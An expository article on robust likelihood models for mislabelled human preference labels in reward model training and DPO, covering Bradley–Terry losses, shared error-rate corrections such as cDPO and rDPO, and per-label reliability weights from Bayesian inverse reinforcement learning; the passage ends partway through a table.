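# Robust likelihood models for mislabelled human preferences in reward model training

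## Preference comparisons, reward models and wrong labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems, especially language models, on human judgements of their outputs. People compare two outputs and label the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to give outputs scores that agree with these labels, and further training then teaches the language model to produce outputs that score well. Some labels are wrong because people misread, hurry, guess and occasionally lie, but standard training treats every label as correct. Robust likelihood models instead treat the reliability of each label or annotator as unknown, and estimate it from the same data as the reward.

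### Collecting a comparison

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and game-playing agents. Contractors could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them. Answers took three to five seconds on average. Each label gave all its weight to the preferred clip, or half to each clip if the contractor called them equal. The database excluded pairs that the contractor could not compare.

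To compare language model responses, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks a preference on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Most projects train only on which response was preferred, so "much better" and "barely better" become the same label.

Some preference datasets collect labels from several people for each comparison. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset from NVIDIA, three to five annotators judged each pair and had to choose a side. The collectors kept the three most similar answers for each pair and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two steps. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also used three to five annotators and asked each for a one- or two-sentence justification. Such openness is unusual. Lambert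 writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. When a comparison has only one label, only the rest of the dataset can give reason to doubt it.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. It is usually a language model with a small linear layer added on top. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects these numbers to choices:

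P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

Training looks for the reward model that makes the collected labels as probable as possible. That probability is the likelihood, and in practice one minimises its negative logarithm. Write m for the margin, the score of the reported winner minus the score of the reported loser. Each comparison then contributes

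loss = −log σ(m)

and the derivative of this loss with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). A training step therefore raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(m). This is the gradient weight, and most of what follows turns on it.

| Margin | Probability the model gives the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
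| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

A label at margin −4 has about 55 times as much weight in the gradient as one at +4. This is useful when the label is right, because the model has made a bad mistake and should change, but it also gives the most clearly wrong labels the most influence.

Suppose 100 comparisons are so alike that the model assigns them all the same reward difference, and five of the labels are flipped. If the difference is 4, the 95 correct labels pull it up with a total weight of 1.7, and the five flipped ones pull it down with 4.9. The difference shrinks until the two sides balance, at log(95/5), or 2.9. With thirty flipped labels, it settles at 0.85. The model still ranks the better output first, but with less confidence. Real datasets, however, mix many kinds of comparison, and if flips are common in some and rare in others,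 the differences shrink unevenly and the ranking may change. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as underfitting, because the model fits the clean majority less well in order to reduce the large losses on a few outliers.

A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports for reward models. This is one more reason for the common practice of training for only one pass over the data.

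If wrong labels tend to have negative margins, a negative margin is evidence that a label is wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. The researchers trained ten reward models and averaged each comparison's margin across them. A comparison about how to study for a test had an average margin of −5.86. Another, in which both responses to a request for a running routine asked what kind the user wanted, had an average margin of 0.0027. A refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher on average than an answer that complied.

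Wang and colleagues then sorted the training data by average margin, split it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on validation data, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. When they flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths and retrained, performance improved.

Part of that result is expected, because a model trained on comparisons chosen for contradicting the majority will also contradict it, whether or not the majority is right. A check with GPT-4 is more independent, though it introduces that model's own biases. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16% of the 500 validation comparisons with the lowest margins, 54% of those with margins near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest margins.

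### The same margin in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on comparisons directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF goal, which is high reward with a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for drifting away from a frozen reference model. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives response y, and π₀(y) the reference model's probability. The best trade-off has a known form, which one can solve for the reward:

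π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, so r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. It depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's:

m = β [log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π₀(loser))]

The loss is again −log σ(m), and the gradient weight is again 1 − σ(m). A correction defined in terms of the margin m therefore has the same algebraic form in DPO and reward models.

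DPO normally starts with the trained model equal to the reference. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works out that every margin is then exactly zero and every label, right or wrong, has a gradient weight of one half. Margins therefore can't help identify wrong labels until training on the correct majority has changed the model. A wrong label also acts on the language model itself, as a "direct gradient on the policy" (*PLC-DPO*, 2026), with no reward model in between that someone could inspect or repair. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the gradient weight altogether could make the language model degenerate, so the remaining option is to change the weight for some labels and keep it for the others.

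### Kinds of wrong label

The source of a wrong label affects how much harm it does and whether anyone can find it. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) describe an annotator by a noise function, which gives the probability, for any two outputs, that the label reverses the true preference.

If that function is a constant, the flips are random. Slips of the hand and lapses of attention are close to random. Christiano and colleagues similarly treated one answer in ten as random when they fitted their reward model, reasoning that people have a constant chance of error however obvious the choice. The plain Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for such errors, because it gives mistakes a probability near zero when the reward difference is large. Random flips favour no style or topic, so their main effect is the loss of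 confidence shown in the example of the 100 comparisons.

When two outputs are nearly tied, whether a label favouring the lesser one is wrong is partly a matter of definition. At a reward difference of 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the lesser output will win 45% of the time. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own judgements after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side again in 17 of 29 comparisons they had first marked "slightly better" and in 34 of 46 they had marked "much better". As one would expect, they repeated strong preferences more often, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. It is at least as interesting that they failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences. Near-ties do fairly little damage to a reward model because their margins are small and,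 as long as only chance decides them, their effects roughly cancel.

Near-ties and plain errors can be hard to tell apart. In one of their simulations, Bukharin and colleagues divide the true reward difference by a "temperature" before drawing the label. A difference of 4 produces a wrong label 21% of the time at a temperature of 3, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1.

Errors that depend on features of the outputs are worse, because they bias the data in the same direction. If an annotator tires of long answers and picks the short ones, thousands of comparisons will consistently suggest that short answers are better. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) simulates this by flipping labels according to response length. Lambert lists real annotators' biases, including preferences for flattery, verbosity, certain formatting, and responses that open well. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu,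 Ye and colleagues (2025) let the probability of a flip depend on length, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the margin.

Biased labels are hard to detect because a reward model can learn the bias. Once it has, the biased labels have positive margins, produce small gradients and look like good data, while correct labels that go against the bias look suspect. Li and colleagues tested RIME, a method designed to filter out random flips, on simulated movement tasks with scripted annotators. Some feature-dependent errors badly degraded its performance, and methods with no filter did better in most settings. There were exceptions, such as a walking task where RIME handled flips tied to the force in the robot's joints better than random ones.

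Unlike all of these, deliberate mislabelling involves someone choosing which labels to corrupt. Bukharin and colleagues give the example of annotators who mark hate speech as acceptable in the training data for a company's content moderation system. Labels from an annotator who always lies are still useful, because they can simply be reversed. An annotator who answers truthfully on most topics and lies on one is much harder to catch, and can produce labels with the same consistent slant as an ordinary bias.

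### Latent variables and the treatment of a suspect label

A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model includes but that nobody has observed. The reward is a latent variable because no dataset records it, and the reward model has to infer it from choices. Robust methods add at least one more, such as whether a label was flipped or how reliable an annotator is. Xu and colleagues describe labelling in two stages. The annotator first forms a preference, which follows the Bradley–Terry model, and something may then flip it before it reaches the dataset, which contains only the final label.

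One can still use the margin to estimate how likely a label is to be wrong. Suppose one label in ten is flipped, and a good reward model gives a comparison a margin of −4. The probability that the annotator preferred the lower-scoring output and the label is faithful is 0.9 × 0.018, or 0.016. The probability that the annotator preferred the other output and the label was flipped is 0.1 × 0.982, or 0.098. A flip is therefore six times as likely as a faithful label, which gives it a probability of 86%. At a margin of −1, that probability is only 23%. This calculation assumes a good reward model, but the margin comes from a model trained on the labels in doubt, so these methods estimate the reward and the reliabilities together.

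One can down-weight, discard or reverse a suspect label. At margin −4, a fully trusted label exerts a pull of 0.98 in the reported direction. Down-weighting it to a tenth reduces the pull to 0.098, and discarding it removes the pull entirely. Reversing it changes the margin to +4 and produces a pull of 0.02 the other way. At large negative margins, nearly all the immediate benefit comes from removing the bad pull. Reversal adds little because the model already agrees with the corrected label. Reversal can teach the model more at smaller negative margins, but the label is also less likely to be wrong there. At margin −0.5, a reversed label would exert a pull of 0.38, and the probability of a flip in the same example is only 15%.

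Published methods put these treatments on different scales, which are easy to confuse. Where a weight multiplies the loss, a weight of 0 discards the label, and no weight between 0 and 1 can reverse it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) instead applies a reliability weight to the probability of the label. There, 1 means full trust, 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it.

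A correct label on a hard case that the model has not yet learned also has a negative margin, so the margin alone cannot distinguish it from a flipped label. Reversing that label trains the model on its own mistake, whereas discarding it only loses one useful example.

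## Likelihoods with one error rate for the whole dataset

The simplest robust likelihood assumes that every label has the same probability e of being flipped. A reported label is then either faithful or flipped, and its probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(reported label) = (1 − e) σ(m) + e (1 − σ(m)) = e + (1 − 2e) σ(m)

When the error rate e is 0, the model is the plain Bradley–Terry model. When e is 0.5, every label has probability 0.5 whatever the rewards are, so the data carry no information about the rewards. For values in between, the probability of a label stays between e and 1 − e. At e = 0.1, for example, it stays between 0.1 and 0.9, so the loss on a label that contradicts the rewards can't exceed −log 0.1, or about 2.3, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit.

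Statisticians developed this model long before reward models existed. Copas (1988), in *Binary Regression Models for Contaminated Data*, proposed a model for yes-or-no data with a small number of misrecorded answers. Ren, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Robust high-dimensional regression for data with anomalous responses*, describe it as logistic regression with a constant probability of mislabelling. Logistic regression predicts a binary answer by applying σ to a score, so replacing the score with a margin gives the formula above. Copas also observed that fits designed to resist outliers produce larger coefficients than ordinary maximum likelihood, and concluded that these coefficients need shrinking. A plausible reason is that a fit which discounts contradictory answers also discounts some correct ones, so the data appear less noisy than they are.

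Christiano and colleagues applied the same idea to reward models by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so this corresponds to e = 0.05. They ran ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, but never removed this assumption, so we can't tell how much it helped. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they did not explain the 10% figure. It uses the same formula but fits the probability of a random answer to the data.

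Fitting the error rate e requires some comparisons with a clear winner. When the reward margin m is small, the probability of a label is roughly 1/2 + (1 − 2e)m/4. Doubling the rewards then has the same effect as doubling 1 − 2e, so the data can't distinguish careless annotators from outputs of similar quality. The error rate can be separated from the reward scale only at large margins, where it is the share of labels that still favour the worse output.

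### How a shared rate gives unequal weights

Differentiating the negative logarithm of the probability gives the gradient weight:

weight = (1 − 2e) σ(m) (1 − σ(m)) / (e + (1 − 2e) σ(m))

This has a simpler form. Let q be the probability that the label is faithful, given its margin. By Bayes' rule q = (1 − e) σ(m) / (e + (1 − 2e) σ(m)), and a little algebra turns the weight into

weight = q − σ(m)

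In the earlier example, where one label in ten was flipped, a label at margin −4 had an 86% probability of being flipped. So q is 0.14, σ(−4) is 0.02, and the weight is 0.14 − 0.02 = 0.12, compared with 0.98 under the plain model. Weights differ between labels because the margins differ, even though the error rate is the same for every label.

Bayes' rule also gives q = σ(m + c), where c = log((1 − e)/e). The weight is then σ(m + c) − σ(m), which is largest at m = −c/2 and falls towards zero in both directions. At e = 0.1, c is 2.2 and the weight peaks at 0.5, at a margin of −1.1. Labels that the model mildly contradicts therefore have the most influence, and labels that it contradicts more strongly have less.

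Since q is always larger than σ(m), the weight is always positive. The shared-rate likelihood can reduce a suspect label's influence almost to zero, but it never pushes the model against the label.

### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Two well-known variants of DPO also assume a shared error rate but use it differently. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, is a form of label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with something a little less certain. It trains on the reported label with weight 1 − e and on its reverse with weight e:

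cDPO loss = −(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits cDPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell and notes that Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the same loss. It also shows how cDPO relates to the shared-rate likelihood. The likelihood takes the logarithm of an average, while cDPO takes the average of two logarithms, so by Jensen's inequality the cDPO loss is at least as large. The gap is wide when the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, which is where robustness matters. For a label at margin −4 and e = 0.1, the shared-rate loss is 2.2 and the cDPO loss is 3.6.

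Chowdhury and colleagues propose a different correction, robust DPO or rDPO, which subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it and then rescales:

rDPO loss = [−(1 − e) log σ(m) + e log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

Because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) is simply m, both losses reduce to the plain loss plus a term proportional to the margin:

cDPO loss = −log σ(m) + e·m

rDPO loss = −log σ(m) − [e / (1 − 2e)]·m

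So cDPO adds a fixed penalty to the loss for every unit of margin, and rDPO subtracts a fixed amount. In the gradient, cDPO subtracts e from every label's weight and rDPO adds e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.125 at e = 0.1.

| Margin | Plain weight | Shared-rate likelihood | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
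| −2 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.11 |

Neither method can identify a wrong label, because each makes the same adjustment to every label, whether or not it matches the model's prediction. A flipped label at margin −4 keeps nine tenths of its influence under cDPO and gains influence under rDPO. cDPO mainly changes the effect of labels with large positive margins. Its weight turns negative above a margin of 2.2, so it reduces the margins of confident predictions even when they are right.

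Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes harder on flipped labels than the plain loss does, but they argue that it is still robust because it also pushes harder on the correct labels, of which there are more. Take ten near-identical comparisons to which the model gives a reward difference of 4, with nine correct labels and one flipped. Under the plain loss, the nine correct labels pull the difference up with a total strength of 0.16 and the flipped one pulls it down with 0.98, for a net pull of −0.82. Under rDPO, the nine pull up with 1.29 and the flipped one pulls down with 1.11, for a net pull of +0.18, the same as ten correct labels would give under the plain loss.

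The rDPO loss is unbiased in the sense that, averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss DPO would have had on the unflipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues use this to prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. The proof assumes a known error rate e below one half, a simple (log-linear) class of policies, and a starting model that covers the relevant range of responses. Under those conditions, the shortfall shrinks as data accumulate, as it would with clean labels, but rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data. That is 1.6 times as much at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

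The extra data are needed to average out the noise that the correction adds. At e = 0.1 and a true reward difference of 4, the rDPO loss on a single label has a standard deviation of 1.5, while the clean loss it estimates is only 0.02. The weight also never falls below 0.125, however well the model fits a label. A network that can memorise its training data can therefore lower the loss indefinitely by widening every margin, including those of the flipped labels. The guarantee avoids this by assuming bounded rewards.

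Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both the shared-rate likelihood and cDPO because the average loss of each differs from the clean loss. This objection is serious for cDPO but matters much less for the shared-rate likelihood, because a biased loss need not give a biased estimate. If the error rate is right and labels are flipped at random, the shared-rate likelihood is the correct likelihood for the data, and with enough comparisons it recovers the true reward differences. It does so by discounting labels that look wrong, whereas rDPO relies on the errors cancelling.

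### A test in simulated control

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of label smoothing on preferences in *B-Pref*, a benchmark that trains simulated robots with scripted annotators who have human failings. One of these annotators always identifies the better clip but then reverses its answer 10% of the time. For a two-legged walking task, the researchers gave 500 of its labels to PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns a reward from comparisons while it trains the robot. Smoothing changed each label of 1 to 0.95 and each 0 to 0.05. The gains over five runs were "marginal".

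Lee and colleagues attribute this recipe to Christiano and colleagues, who instead put the random answers into the predicted probability. That gives the shared-rate likelihood, whereas softening the label gives the cDPO loss. At e = 0.05, a label at margin −4 has a gradient weight of 0.93 under smoothing and 0.24 under the shared-rate likelihood. The smoothing also assumed half the actual error rate, but the correct rate would have lowered its weight only from 0.93 to 0.88. The disappointing result is therefore expected from the gradient of the smoothed loss, and it is not evidence against the shared-rate likelihood.

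### When the assumed rate is wrong

Suppose that many comparisons have the same true reward difference, and that a share p of their labels favour the better output. The plain loss is minimised when σ(fitted difference) = p. If the assumed error rate is e, the shared-rate likelihood and rDPO both give σ(fitted difference) = (p − e)/(1 − 2e), which undoes the effect of the flips. cDPO gives σ(fitted difference) = e + (1 − 2e)p, which applies that effect a second time. The table shows the results for e = 10%.

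| True difference | Actual error rate | Plain loss | cDPO | Shared-rate likelihood and rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.42 | 1.07 | 2 |
| 4 | 10% | 2.05 | 1.44 | 4 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0% | 2 | 1.42 | 3.71 |
| 4 | 0% | 4 | 2.05 | no finite value |

On clean labels, cDPO makes the model underconfident, while the other two methods exaggerate reward differences. They assume that 10% of labels are wrong even in the most obvious cases, so when only 2% go against the better output, they estimate an enormous reward difference. The same thing happens on noisy data if the assumed rate is too high, so it is safer to guess too low. With a true difference of 4 and an actual error rate of 10%, assuming 5% gives an estimate of 2.6, while assuming 15% gives no finite estimate.

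In practice, short training runs and limits on score size stop rewards from growing indefinitely. The shared-rate likelihood also limits this growth somewhat, because its gradient approaches zero at large positive margins, while that of rDPO does not. In DPO, an exaggerated reward difference means the language model has moved further from its reference model than the preferences justify.

The shared-rate likelihood also weakens learning from correct labels in clean data. If the model has not yet learned a case, its correct label loses as much influence as a flipped label with the same margin. At a margin of −4, the label's gradient is an eighth of its usual size.

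Simulations by Ren and colleagues show roughly how large these effects are in ordinary logistic regression. They generated data with 1,000 candidate predictors, of which 16 mattered, and compared a plain fit with one that assumed a constant mislabelling rate. With 400 clean observations, the two did about equally well, with average coefficient errors of 1.27 for the plain fit and 1.32 for the constant-rate fit. They then mislabelled 5% of the true zeros and 20% of the true ones. The plain fit's error rose to 3.03 and the constant-rate fit's to 2.72, so modelling the mislabelling removed less than a fifth of the increase. A third method, which down-weights poorly fitting observations without modelling an error rate, had an error of 1.45. The constant-rate model was at a disadvantage because the true mislabelling rates were unequal, but real annotators' rates are unlikely to be equal either.

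The user has to choose the error rate, e, because neither cDPO nor rDPO can learn it by minimising its own loss. If margins are positive on average, raising e always increases the cDPO loss and lowers the rDPO loss. The manual for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a tool for training language models with DPO, lists rDPO as an option for which the user supplies a flip probability between 0 and 0.5. The true error rate of Anthropic's dialogue data is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on test comparisons. That is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but it is weak evidence that a tenth of the labels are wrong, because 0.1 was the lowest value they tried.

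A single error rate can distort reward estimates even when it equals the dataset's true average. Suppose half of a dataset has clean labels, the other half has an error rate of 20%, and the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of comparison. The average rate is 10%. For a true reward difference of 2 in both halves, the plain loss would give 2.0 in the clean half and 1.0 in the noisy one. The shared-rate likelihood and rDPO, set to 10%, would give 3.7 and 1.3, widening the gap between the halves from 1.0 to 2.4. If the errors come from particular people, a separate rate for each annotator can fix this. If they depend on the kind of comparison, the model needs reliabilities that vary from one label to the next.

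## Inferring the reliability of each demonstration

*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) presents a model with a separate reliability for every observation. It appeared three years before Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of video clips, and was built for demonstrations, which record what people did instead of which output they preferred. Much of the model carries over to comparisons, because a comparison is also a choice between options.

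### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) traces IRL to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, though Kalman had formulated essentially the same problem for control systems in 1964. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes two early motives for the field, which were to model how people and animals learn and to obtain a reward with which to train an agent.

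Take a taxi driver. The state s is the road segment the taxi is on, and an action a is a turn onto the next segment. Each segment has a hidden cost, which is a negative reward. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the driver can expect after taking action a and then driving as well as possible. Most Bayesian IRL methods assume that the driver chooses actions with these probabilities:

P(a in state s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′)), summing over all available actions a′

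This is the softmax likelihood, and α sets how closely the choice follows the reward. If three turns have values of 2, 1 and 0, a driver with α = 1 takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With α = 0.1 the shares are 37%, 33% and 30%, so we can learn almost nothing about the roads from the driver's choice. Zheng and colleagues call α the temperature parameter, but it is the inverse of a temperature like the one in Bukharin and colleagues' simulations.

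Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007, used one known α for all the data. The likelihood alone can't determine α, because doubling every reward and halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) removes this ambiguity by making the reward's coefficients sum to one. Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead put priors on both the rewards and the shared α and estimated them together. In grid worlds with perfect demonstrators, their estimate of α rose well above the usual default of 1, and the resulting rewards led to better behaviour. On 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis, their method also predicted the drivers' routes better than the alternatives they tried. But a single α describes the average quality of the data, so, like a single error rate, it can't distinguish one bad trip from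 the good ones.

### A reliability weight for every action

Zheng and colleagues give each observed action its own α, between 0 and 1, and treat it as a latent variable. They had in mind new taxi drivers, who may have wrong ideas about which roads are fast, and dishonest ones, who may take detours to raise the fare. In both cases they expected the noise to be sparse, with most actions close to optimal and a few badly wrong.

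The prior on α therefore has to favour values near 1 without making values near 0 too improbable. Zheng and colleagues found no convenient distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that did this, so they changed the variable:

α = exp(−γ²)

Now γ can be any real number. At γ = 0 the action has full weight, at γ = ±0.83 the weight is 0.5, and at γ = ±1.5 it is 0.1. They gave γ a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails:

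P(γ) = (b/2) exp(−b|γ|)

The larger b is, the more strongly the prior holds γ near zero and α near 1. (The density as printed has b² in place of b, but the mixture formula and the updating rule in the same paper both correspond to b.)

For comparison, they tried a Gaussian prior on γ with the same height at zero. The table shows the distribution of α under each prior at b² = 1.5, the setting they used.

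| Reliability weight α | Laplace prior | Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 33% | 38% |
| below 0.5 | 36% | 20% |
| below 0.1 | 16% | 2% |
| below 0.01 | 7% | 0.1% |

The two priors are similar near full trust, but the Laplace prior gives about eight times as much probability to α below 0.1 as the Gaussian prior does. When an action makes no sense under the current reward, its weight can fall close to zero under the Laplace prior, while the action remains partly trusted under the Gaussian prior. At this setting, however, the Laplace prior puts more than a third of all weights below 0.5, so it is less sparse than the description of the noise suggests.

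### Estimating the weights and the reward together

The fitting algorithm is a form of expectation-maximization (EM). It alternates between an E-step, which estimates how reliable each action is while holding the reward fixed, and an M-step, which updates the reward while holding those estimates fixed.

The E-step needs the posterior distribution of γ for each action, which is proportional to the softmax likelihood times the prior. This has no closed form. It is also awkward to sample from, because the Laplace density has a kink at zero and its product with the likelihood can have both a peak and a dip on the same side of zero. Zheng and colleagues get around this by writing the Laplace distribution as an infinite mixture of Gaussians with different variances τ:

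Laplace(γ) = ∫ Normal(γ; 0, τ) · (b²/2) exp(−b²τ/2) dτ

In effect, each action has its own variance τ, drawn from an exponential distribution, and its γ is drawn from a Gaussian with that variance. The prior on γ is smooth once τ is known, but the model now has a second latent variable per action, which the algorithm handles as the precision λ = 1/τ.

The next part is variational inference, which replaces a difficult distribution with the closest one of a simpler form. Here the simpler form treats γ and λ as independent, and the algorithm updates them in turn:

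average of λ = b / √(average of γ²)

new distribution of γ ∝ P(action given γ) · Normal(γ; 0, 1 / average of λ)

When an action contradicts the current reward, the likelihood pushes γ away from zero, so the average of γ² rises and λ falls. The Gaussian then widens, which lets γ move further from zero in the next round. When an action fits the reward, the likelihood keeps γ small, so λ rises and the Gaussian tightens around zero. This feedback produces the long tail that a single fixed Gaussian lacks.

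The average of γ² has no closed form either, so the algorithm estimates it by importance sampling. The distribution of γ is symmetric about zero and has only one peak on the positive side. The algorithm finds that peak, fits a Gaussian there, draws samples from it, and weights each sample by the ratio of the true density to the Gaussian's. Once the updates have converged, it reuses the last samples to calculate the averages of exp(−γ²) and its square. The first average is the action's estimated reliability weight. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 80 samples were enough on average, and the updates usually converged in fewer than ten rounds.

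The M-step uses the expected log-likelihood of each action:

E[α] Q(s, a) − E[log Σ exp(α Q(s, a′))]

The second term is again intractable, so Zheng and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that depends only on the averages of α and α². When α is almost certainly near zero, both terms barely change with the reward, so the action has almost no effect on the estimate. The algorithm then takes a random walk through possible rewards, spending more time on the more probable ones, and returns the average of the rewards it visited.

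Averaging the plausible rewards can imply the wrong action. In Choi and Kim's example, a chain of five states, the average reward does so in one state, even though the single most probable reward implies the right action in every state. Each new reward also changes the Q-values, so IRL methods of this type must solve a planning problem repeatedly. Bajgar and colleagues call this a notorious obstacle and write that earlier Bayesian methods were generally limited to small problems. Their own method learns from raw video game images, but returns to one rationality coefficient for all demonstrations.

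### Grid worlds and Shenzhen taxis

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on grid worlds, boards on which a simulated agent moves from square to square towards an exit and incurs a cost on each square. The agents sampled their moves from the softmax likelihood with the true costs. The researchers drew α from a distribution with a mean of 0.1 for a random 10% of the trajectories, and from one with a mean of 0.9 for the rest. They gave all the actions in a trajectory a single shared weight to make bad trajectories easier to detect. They also halved the strength of the prior, and say they tuned both settings carefully.

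The Laplace prior consistently recovered the costs more accurately, ranked the available moves better, and separated anomalous trajectories from normal ones more clearly than either the matched Gaussian prior or the original Bayesian IRL. The original Bayesian IRL, which has no noise model and trusts every action fully, did poorly on all three measures.

These simulations favour the method because they generate the data from its own likelihood, and because the bad trajectories are erratic instead of following some other goal. The Gaussian prior was also at a disadvantage for a reason other than its shape, since matching the two priors at zero gave it a variance of only 0.42, against 1.33 for the Laplace prior. A wider Gaussian might have reduced the gap between them.

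The taxi data are a harder test. Zheng and colleagues selected more than 3,000 trajectories from a region of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments and tried to recover the hidden cost of each segment. They built a training set in which 10% of trajectories were anomalous, because either the taxi had no passenger or human labellers had marked an obvious detour. Drivers of empty taxis are looking for customers, so they have a different goal from drivers carrying passengers. The test set was 15% of the trajectories and included no empty taxis.

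Nobody knows the true costs of the roads, so the researchers measured how well each model predicted the test trips. The Laplace version did clearly better than the other two. Its negative log-likelihoods clustered around 0.04, which corresponds to a probability of about 96% per turn. It was also best at identifying the empty taxis in training sets from four different days. Zheng and colleagues conclude that sparse noise is common in real routing data, but their experiment can't show this, because they set the share of empty taxi trips at 10% themselves. It does show that the method can find trips with a different purpose when such trips are a small minority.

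They also varied b² from 0.5 to 4.0 and measured how well the method detected empty taxis. Performance changed little over most of the range but could decline at the high end. As b² rises, the prior probability of a weight below 0.1 falls from 34% to 5%, so performance suffered less when the prior put far too much probability on low weights than when it put too little. The test used one dataset with one proportion of anomalies, and the best setting could differ elsewhere.

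### The same model for comparisons

With only two options, the softmax becomes the Bradley–Terry model with a scaled margin:

P(reported label) = σ(αm)

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes this as the most common way to model human feedback in reward learning, usually with one α for everybody. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses α to represent an annotator's commitment to the task, where α = 1 gives the ideal Bradley–Terry model and α = 0 gives random labels. Comparisons are also easier to fit than demonstrations because a reward model calculates the margin directly, without solving a planning problem.

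The gradient weight is now α(1 − σ(αm)). At a margin of −4 it is 0.98 for α = 1, 0.44 for α = 0.5 and 0.06 for α = 0.1. A small α makes the label uninformative. But like the shared-rate likelihood, the model can't reverse the label, because α is never negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) allows α to be negative, so that the model can also learn from an annotator who always lies. This creates an ambiguity, because changing the sign of every reward and every α leaves the likelihood the same.

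A low α and a high error rate also describe different kinds of annotator. An annotator with α = 0.5 picks the worse output 38% of the time when the true reward difference is 1, 12% when it is 4 and 2% when it is 8. A fixed error rate doesn't shrink as the difference grows, so scaling the margin is a better model of people who have trouble telling similar outputs apart than of people who sometimes press the wrong button.

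The prior matters even more for comparisons than for demonstrations. Without a prior, the likelihood is highest when every label with a positive margin has α = 1 and every label with a negative margin has α = 0. Labels that contradict the reward model's ranking would then have no effect on training, including those that could correct its errors.

A single comparison also provides little evidence about its own reliability. At margin −4, setting α to 0 instead of 1 raises the probability of the label from 0.018 to 0.5, a factor of 28. The table applies the two priors above, at full strength, to a single comparison with a known margin.

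| Margin | Average α, Laplace prior | Average α, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| no label yet | 0.61 | 0.74 |
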